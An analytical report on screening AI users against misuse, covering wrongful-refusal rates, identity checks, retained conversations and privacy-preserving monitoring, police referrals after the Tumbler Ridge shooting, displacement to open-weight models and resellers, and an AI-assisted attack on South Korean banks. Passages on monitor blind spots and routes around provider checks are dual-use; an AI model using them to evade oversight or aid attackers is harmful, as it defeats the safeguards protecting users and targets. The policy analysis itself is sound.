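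Companies can measure wrongful refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a filter for questions about weapons of mass destruction raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The equivalent figure for an identity check would be the share of honest applicants who fail it.

### Appeals

An appeal lets a person correct a false alarm, but OpenAI's users have a clearer right to one after a ban than after a failed verification. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises to review appeals from people it has banned for breaking its rules, including those it suspects of planning violence. A researcher who fails verification for Daybreak because their passport is unreadable can at best try again.

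Appeals also let some malicious users back in. Among a million users, 100 of them malicious, Corll's detector would flag 91 malicious users and about 12,000 innocent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the flagged innocent users appeal and 90% of them are reinstated, while a fifth of the flagged malicious users appeal and half of them are reinstated. About 5,400 innocent users and nine malicious ones would return, so the provider would stop 82 of the 100 malicious users instead of 91. At half an hour per appeal, the reviews would take about 3,000 hours.

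Innocent users would appeal more successfully if they knew the reason for the decision, but a detailed reason can also help an attacker avoid detection next time. That risk does not justify withholding every reason, because a provider reveals nothing about how it detects misuse when it tells applicants that it does not serve their country or that a photo was blurred.

### Who is most likely to fail a check?

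Honest people fail these checks more often when they have little paperwork. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them, and students may be skilled but lack professional experience. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official identity document.

Other requirements cost money or depend on someone else's decision. An individual applying for Daybreak needs a paid plan and a physical security key. Employer-managed accounts cannot use the security settings required of individuals, so an employee with one has to either open a personal account or wait for the employer to apply.

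A provider may reject people in countries it distrusts or does not serve without examining their documents. Hospitals and banks in those countries would have fewer local specialists who can use the best models to test their defences, but attackers abroad could reach them as easily as before.

### De-risking by banks

Companies may exclude a whole group of customers when that is cheaper than judging each one. Banks do this in a well-documented practice called de-risking. Suppose a small charity that works in Somalia earns its bank $500 a year, and a proper review of its payments costs $2,000. The bank loses money on the account even if it is certain that the charity is honest, and a mistake could lead to a fine, so it is financially better off closing the account.

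In 2017, the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits, published a survey of American charities working abroad. Two-thirds had had problems with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common, affecting 37%, while about 6% had had accounts closed. When they couldn't send money through a bank, 42% sometimes carried cash, which is harder for the authorities to trace.

Other surveys found the same pattern elsewhere. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of national banking authorities and 75% of large international banks reported a decline in correspondent banking, the arrangements through which banks make payments in other countries. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts over the previous three years because of money-laundering risk. Some of these closures followed specific suspicious transactions, so not all of them were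 de-risking. But about 80% of the banks also restricted or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high-risk.

The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in de-risking, and that compliance costs make some customers unprofitable. A $20 subscription leaves an AI company even less money to review a customer than the charity's account leaves a bank. If governments fined AI companies for misuse but not for wrongful refusals, the companies would have a strong reason to drop independent security researchers or whole countries without judging anyone's intent.

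A regulator could weaken this incentive by making it harder for a company to refuse people. It could require the company to publish its refusal rates by country and type of applicant, or to review each applicant individually. The company would then have to accept some people it finds hard to judge, and a few of them might be malicious.

### Identity documents in other companies' hands

People can't change their faces as easily as a stolen password, and replacing a passport takes time and money. Yet companies that verify identities often pass records of both to contractors. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed data held by a customer-service contractor. They may have obtained photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. The process for correcting a false alarm had therefore exposed users to a worse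 harm. ChatGPT users whom OpenAI's software mistakes for minors also have to verify their age through a contractor.

A promise to quickly delete documents protects users only if the company keeps it. In July 2025, attackers took about 72,000 images from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they date. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification. Under its privacy policy, Tea was supposed to delete such images once it had verified the user.

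In February 2026, security researchers reported finding some code from Persona, which checks documents for both OpenAI and Anthropic, on a publicly accessible server. The code described software that could compare faces with watchlists and search for unfavourable news about a person. The reports suggested that an identity check can involve much more than confirming that a passport is genuine. They did not reveal a breach like Discord's, and Persona said no personal data had leaked.

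Cryptographic credentials would let an AI company check one fact about a person without seeing their documents. A government office or professional body would examine the person's papers once and issue a digitally signed credential to their phone. If the company asked whether the person was an adult or an accredited tester, the phone would send a mathematical proof that a valid credential contains that fact. The proof would reveal nothing else in the credential, including the person's name.

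*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that could also make bans last. The phone combines a secret stored in the credential with the service's name to produce a pseudonym. A person keeps the same pseudonym within a service, so a ban remains in force, but has a different one at each service, so companies can't combine their records.

Because of this privacy, providers could not share lists of banned users, compare a customer's name with a sanctions list or give police a name after an attack. A member could still lend the phone to someone else. The credential also doesn't help people whose papers the issuer won't accept. It suits low-risk capabilities, where a provider mainly wants to confirm that the user is an adult or keep out banned users. For capabilities that could help someone attack a power grid, providers will probably insist on a name.

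### Retained conversations

Monitoring patterns of use requires a record of that use. Many business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which an AI company doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it made 30 days of retention a condition of using them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company needs the data to look for misuse across many requests.

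Under Anthropic's policy, no employee can read the retained data by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, only a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

A thirty-day retention period is a compromise between privacy and detection. It would cover the three weeks in which attackers used a stolen API key, but not all of a distillation campaign that ran from July to September, unless the systems flagged part of it early. A shorter period would protect users' privacy better but miss more of these slow operations.

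Retained data can also reach people the policy does not mention. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other information such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. Courts can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force until September. It did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not keep their data.

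Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* lists Microsoft among the companies that reacted to it. On 19 August, OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by previewing an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic announced its own alternative in September. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule remains the default for its strongest models, but eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention until the new system is ready.

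### Monitoring without reading conversations

Both alternatives let software look for patterns without letting the companies' employees read the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related requests together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of any suspected misuse. OpenAI can then restrict the customer, who may choose to disclose the conversations in an appeal. Customers without data retention now have to set up this system before using GPT-6 Cyber.

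Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also keeps the records in the customer's cloud storage, but it sends the flags to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the customer's staff can then investigate, with no need for review by Anthropic employees. This works well if a thief has stolen a bank's credentials or a bank employee is misusing the model. It would work badly if the customer were malicious, because the flags would go to the suspect. Anthropic keeps its real-time filters and can withdraw the arrangement if a customer misuses the model.

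Human review is the main loss under both systems. An Anthropic or OpenAI investigator who can't read a conversation will find it harder to tell an authorised security test from a break-in, so the provider must either act on weaker evidence or trust the customer. Investigators may also find it harder to link accounts across companies when each company holds its own records.

Anthropic negotiated these arrangements with large businesses. It consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators classify as globally important. People with ordinary Claude subscriptions had no such choice, because Anthropic already retained their conversations.

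Anthropic has also tried to learn how people use its AI overall without having analysts read individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes its system. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system then removes descriptions that might identify someone and groups with too few users, so an analyst sees only that many people asked about, for example, tax returns.

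Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. It also showed that Anthropic's other safeguards had been wrongly flagging job seekers who uploaded their own CVs, which contain personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat. A provider could fix such errors for a whole group at once, without waiting for each person to appeal.

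Clio protects individuals by removing small groups from its results, but this also hides a lone attacker with an unusual project. The anonymous results can show a provider where to look for misuse, but an analyst who sees only a description of a spam network can't ban its members. Anthropic therefore ran a separate version for safety investigations, which gave up anonymity by keeping the links to accounts and was limited to a few staff.

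### Chilling effects

People who know they are being watched may avoid lawful activities that could look suspicious. The best evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, found that readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations, with no comparable fall for other groups of articles.

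In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) examined 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches also fell for personally sensitive terms unrelated to security.

Neither study had data on who stopped reading or searching. Some may have had bad intentions, but there are too few such people to explain a fall of a fifth. Both studies also measured how people responded to a dramatic news story about governments, and people may respond differently to a company's privacy policy. On the other hand, people tell chatbots things they wouldn't type into a search engine, so they have more to hold back.

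Chilling effects can also weaken detection. Much of the best evidence of intent in OpenAI's published cases came from users who wrote as if nobody was reading. The more a provider publicises its monitoring, the fewer such users it can expect to find, though publicity may also deter some misuse.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect, Jesse Van Rootselaar, in June 2025. The company had banned her ChatGPT account without telling police.

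CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. Israel National News' *Scene of mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge* relays The Wall Street Journal's account that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided the conversations did not show an imminent risk of serious harm. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by a law firm critical of OpenAI, about a dozen employees reviewed the case.

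The monitoring had flagged someone who, according to police, went on to kill. But a ban can only take away a chatbot's help, which a shooting doesn't require. Van Rootselaar also got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

Yousif reports in *OpenAI vows safety policy changes after Tumbler Ridge shooting* that OpenAI soon promised changes in a letter to Canadian officials, who believed that reporting the account could have prevented the shooting. The company said it would have reported the account under its revised criteria. Its April policy still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but reviewers may now find such a risk even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time.

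The courts may now decide what OpenAI should have done. Lawsuits allege that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia also sued in September over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

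### When should a company tell the police?

The best argument for reporting more readily is that police can combine a weak warning with what they already know. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI presumably knew none of this, so police in Tumbler Ridge might have treated a report as urgent even if it seemed inconclusive to the company. But they might also have done nothing more, since they already had reason for concern and had not prevented the attack.

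The severity of the harm also favours a low threshold for reporting. Suppose, with invented amounts, that a wrongful report costs an innocent person $50,000, and that reporting a real attacker has a 10% chance of preventing $100 million of harm. The expected benefit of reporting a real attacker is then $10 million, so a report is worthwhile if the chance that the person is dangerous exceeds about 0.5%. A company following this rule would accept up to 200 wrongful reports for each correct one.

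Those 200 people are the reason for a higher threshold. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. A report can also lead to someone being detained before a court has decided anything. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The report may have saved the child, but the man's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

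Reporting may cause some of the violence it is meant to prevent. Many American states require therapists to warn the potential victims of dangerous patients. The economist Griffin Edwards found in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that these laws increased homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients stop confiding violent thoughts, or because therapists avoid patients who have them. This is a single study comparing states, and its findings may not apply to chatbots. Still, some people who describe violent thoughts to ChatGPT might otherwise tell nobody, and if fear of being reported keeps them silent, ChatGPT can't encourage them to seek help.

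Lawsuits are likely to push companies towards reporting more. If courts penalise only missed reports, companies will have the same incentive as the banks in Takáts's model to report almost everyone. Companies are not reporting on that scale yet. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals about possible violence between July and September 2026. ChatGPT already had about 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so this is roughly one referral for every four million users.

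By comparison, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of the year. The law requires companies to report this material when they find it, and the material is illegal whatever the user intends. A similar duty to report violent intent would require companies to guess what each user intends.

A company can also respond in ways that harm an innocent person less than a police report would. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. In the October announcement that disclosed the 200 referrals, it added that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone remains fixated on hurting another person. Both measures do little enough harm to be used on weaker evidence. However, someone planning an attack can decline to name a contact, and once ChatGPT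 ends the conversation, the company can no longer see what that person is thinking.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping disrupt violent plans, but Rijo points out that the company has not said how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them or how many conversations it examined. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, and it will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

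The questions that matter most to users are roughly how many reports were justified and whether reviewers treated similar users alike. An independent auditor could answer them by reading a random sample of referrals, and of cases that staff considered but did not refer, and then asking police what happened to each person. The audit would weaken detection only a little if the auditor published error rates and kept the exact criteria confidential. Users would lose some privacy, since another stranger would read the conversations, including those of people whom OpenAI had decided not to refer.

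## Where do refused users go, and can they be stopped there?

A person refused by one AI company can look for help elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. A check at one provider therefore prevents harm only if some refused users give up or the alternatives help them less.

Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time with a company's model and 15% of the time with the best alternative. Suppose also that 80% of the attackers the company refuses switch to the alternative and the rest give up. These numbers are invented. Of 100 refused attackers, 80 would switch and 12 would succeed, compared with 20 who would have succeeded with the company's model, so the refusals would prevent 40% of the successful attacks. If all of them switched and the alternative were just as good, the refusals would prevent none.

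Displacement also raises the threshold for acting on a flag. In the earlier fraud example, suspending a user was worthwhile above a 9% chance of malice because it avoided a $10,000 loss. If displacement means suspension avoids only 40% of that loss, the threshold rises to 20%.

When ordinary crime is blocked in one place, usually far from all of it moves elsewhere. In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular place, such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in about a quarter of their observations, and crime also fell nearby about as often. Refused AI users may be more likely to go elsewhere, because opening another website is easier than finding another house to burgle.

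### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor it, ban its users or recall it. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, notes that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the safeguards resist manipulative prompts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models leaves out open ones.

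The newest estimate of how far these models trail the best closed ones comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. In July 2026, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was about the same. On three new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot AI published in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

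Mythos 5 is one of two models that the US government temporarily put under export controls in June. Five months later, anyone could download a model that was about as good at these tests. Anthropic has since built stronger models, so its vetting is still of some use, but June's most capable model no longer offers attackers much that they can't get elsewhere.

The July estimate, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, shows that the lag depends on the task. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Using different tests, the research group Epoch AI gives a lag of six to seven months for computer attacks in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and an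 average of four months for general capability in *Open-weight models*.

AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so the lag in biology could be different. But if it is close to four months, today's open models are well ahead of the closed ones that novices used in Active Site's laboratory trial in mid-2025.

Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker may choose an open model for its price without ever being refused by a closed one.

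### Resold access and less careful providers

Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and some skill. A refused user who has neither can buy access from a reseller, who holds accounts with AI companies and passes customers' requests through those accounts. Some resellers are legitimate businesses, while others break the AI company's terms or use stolen credentials.

When someone buys access through a reseller, an identity check identifies the reseller rather than the buyer. The reseller's account also mixes many people's requests, so the provider may be unable to reconstruct any one person's history. But a reseller can read buyers' requests, substitute a cheaper model or disappear with their money. The provider can also ban the reseller and cut off all of its customers at once, which makes resold access less dependable than a model the user has downloaded.

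Other refused users will go to a company with looser rules. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Each careful company pays for its own checks, but those checks prevent less misuse when the users it refuses can get help from a competitor.

### What defenders can do with the delay

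If open models are about five months behind, screening access to a new closed model mostly delays misuse by that long. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

As an invented example, suppose 100 attackers a month would use a new capability, and each attack succeeds if its target still has the weakness. Defenders with the same capability repair a tenth of the originally vulnerable systems each month. If attackers and defenders get access at the same time, 550 attacks succeed before the repairs are finished. If a perfect screen keeps attackers out for five months, half of the systems are safe by the time they get access, and only 150 attacks succeed. If one attacker in ten gets past the screen, the total is 190, so even an imperfect screen would prevent most of the successful attacks.

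If defenders repair nothing, attackers will find every system as vulnerable as it was five months earlier. Repairs can also be slow, and the 129,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners found remain dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, another open model, built working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. Software makers can reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner after they publish them.

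In biology, a five-month delay is too short for governments to stockpile a new vaccine or refit the ventilation of public buildings, although they could use several such delays in a row to prepare.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike investigated the servers behind the attacks and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

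Shinhan Bank reported that the theft affected about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). Regulators later confirmed incidents at 16 firms, involving about 100,000 people, but nobody has shown that one attacker caused them all.

The attacker's main tool was Artex, one of the programs associated with the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. A Chinese developer had published it free in July for security testing. Artex has no AI model of its own, so the attacker connected it to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached that model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026).

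The attacker also used Anthropic's Claude Code, which can run on other companies' models. Some sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American commercial model.

An attacker using AI broke into one bank through a service that loan brokers used to check applications, and into another through a system that supported employees' mobile work. Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, describes the attacker as relatively unskilled. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that when asked what the AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers replied, "All of it." But he also said the attacks succeeded because the systems were so poorly secured. This is one of the clearest cases so far of AI replacing an attacker's skill, though only against easy targets.

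CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server with a folder that anyone on the internet could open. The folder contained instructions in Chinese for an AI model on how to test a network's security. The instructions referred to a second server, where folders that were also publicly accessible held the attacker's Artex settings and Claude Code histories.

In one session, the user asked for a CV for a security researcher. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the user gave an age of 26 but had earlier entered a date of birth that would make them 19. In other sessions, the user asked where people sell stolen Korean data. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money, although the records contain no specific plan for making money, according to Bot Mutiny.

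The exposed files revealed the attacker's methods and a possible identity. CrowdStrike couldn't confirm whose personal details it had found, and the authorities had charged nobody by 8 October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*.

That day, Artex's developer announced that the tool would become closed source (The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026)). Copies were already in circulation, so this did not remove it. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that on 13 November the FBI warned that attackers were still using some of these copies, along with a paid edition. Withdrawing Artex did make it riskier to obtain, because one altered copy, which people had downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a hidden backdoor that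 gave outsiders control of the computer running it.

### What an identity check would have changed

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. If the attacker lives there, a document check on every Claude user would probably have stopped them from opening an account in their own name. The check would not have affected Artex, which anyone could download, or the sessions that ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok. A check at DeepSeek might have identified only the reseller.

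A credential check would have been a larger obstacle to getting the most permissive models, since a beginner with no employer or certificates can't qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A CV written by an AI model would not have helped, because Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry. There is no sign that the attacker wanted the CV for that purpose. They may have wanted a job, and honest security researchers also ask for help with their CVs.

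The questions about selling stolen data are much better evidence of intent than a passport would be. A provider that noticed them could have banned the account and warned the banks, but the attacker would probably have had some of the data by then.

Avis (2026) goes too far in arguing, in the newsletter essay *Papers at the Front Door*, that an identity register for AI users would not have helped to find the attacker, who was "hiding behind nothing at all". South Korean police identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks and found that most of them were used to hide the attacker's tracks. A verified account could have given the police a name to investigate, if the account belonged to the attacker and not to a reseller.

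### Orders for synthetic DNA

Some harmful projects have later steps that AI does not remove, and the sellers at those steps can also judge their customers. For example, most people who want a long piece of synthetic DNA order it from a specialised company. A careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, verifies the customer's identity and institution, and asks about the purpose if the sequence is worrying.

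The company therefore has two kinds of evidence that an AI provider often lacks: a specific hazardous product and a laboratory that should be able to explain why it needs that product. If one order in 1,000 contained a worrying sequence, to use an invented figure, a company with 100,000 orders a month would have to question about 100 customers, and its staff could telephone every one of their institutions. In practice, screening varies widely between companies, and researchers testing it have obtained material that it should have stopped.

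At the start of 2026, US law did not require DNA companies to screen their customers. A government framework from 2024 tied screening to federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, and Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. Many of the largest companies already screen under an industry agreement, but a refused customer can try a company outside it.

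### Explosives precursors

Explosives precursors are chemicals that have ordinary uses but can go into homemade bombs. EU rules that took effect in 2021 bar the public from buying the most dangerous ones without a licence. Sellers must ask business customers for identification, their trade and the intended use, and must report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours. The rules also cover online marketplaces. Britain has a similar system. The United States had no comparable general duty on sellers at the start of 2026. Congress had let the country's main security programme for high-risk chemical sites lapse in 2023.

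Voluntary reports from chemical suppliers and shippers have sometimes worked. In 2011, a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and a freight company separately alerted the police. Investigators found that he had been researching targets and collecting bomb materials, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. The supplier only had to notice that an individual was ordering something individuals rarely need, not prove what he intended.

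Sellers are less likely to suspect a buyer with a plausible reason, and reporting a purchase helps only if someone acts on the report. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, bought fertiliser for his bomb through a farming business he had registered. Norway's security service had also received his name on a list of people who had bought chemicals abroad, but did not follow it up in time.

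### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computers powerful enough to run large open-weight models. If they checked their customers' identities, they could restore some of the screening that disappears when a developer publishes a model.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Two years later, the department had not finalized the rule. The November 2026 export rule on remote access does not require identity checks on everyone who rents a server.

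Such a check would reveal little about intent, since a rented computer is even more dual use than a chemical. It would also become less useful as models shrink. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the best models within a year. Universal cloud checks might therefore extend the delay from about five months to a year for a user without expensive hardware, who after that would not need a cloud company.

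### Why physical steps are easier to screen

A downloaded model can be copied easily and endlessly, but chemicals and DNA come from a limited number of suppliers. If a country requires all of them to check their customers, a refused buyer can't simply move to the next one. Delivery also takes time, which gives the seller a chance to ask questions, and it requires an address that investigators can visit. People who already have the skill, and so never consult a model, still need the materials.

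The checks can also reinforce each other. If an AI provider fails to stop 60% of attackers and a DNA company fails to stop 30% of those who reach it, 18% get past both, assuming their errors are independent. But an insider such as Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded had mailed anthrax in 2001, may already have the material at work and never place an order.

Cyberattacks have few steps of this kind. In South Korea, the attacker needed software, servers and an internet connection, which all have many innocent uses. The attacker would have needed a buyer to sell the data, but the customers had lost their privacy before any sale. The best place to stop such an attack is the target's network.

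Banks can stop some fraud at a late stage, because the money still has to move. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they reasonably suspect fraud. Staff can then contact the customer, who may realise that the request was false. Judging a suspicious payment is easier than judging what someone meant to do with a convincing email.

### Is it worth raising the cost?

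Avis fears that attacks like those in South Korea will give governments an excuse to check the identity of everyone who uses AI. On this view, screening mainly burdens law-abiding people, who hand over their documents while criminals use something else. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a host of open-weight models, argues that open systems also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

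Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, considers that argument overstated and points out that criminals can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. If so, making attackers use worse or less reliable tools has value even when the most skilled still get through, because most are less skilled. The South Korean attacker left incriminating folders open to the internet, and someone that careless might well have given up after a few refusals. But Artex was free and the attacker could choose among several models, so a refusal by one company would have hindered them little.

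In the earlier example of 20,000 applicants, the check turned away eight malicious applicants and 999 honest ones. If refusals prevent 40% of the harm, as in the example of displacement, turning away those eight is equivalent to stopping about three attackers, with roughly 310 honest applicants refused for each. If each wrongful refusal costs $1,000, stopping one attacker costs about $310,000. That is far too much to spend on preventing a $10,000 fraud, but it would be cheap if the attacker could otherwise shut down a hospital.
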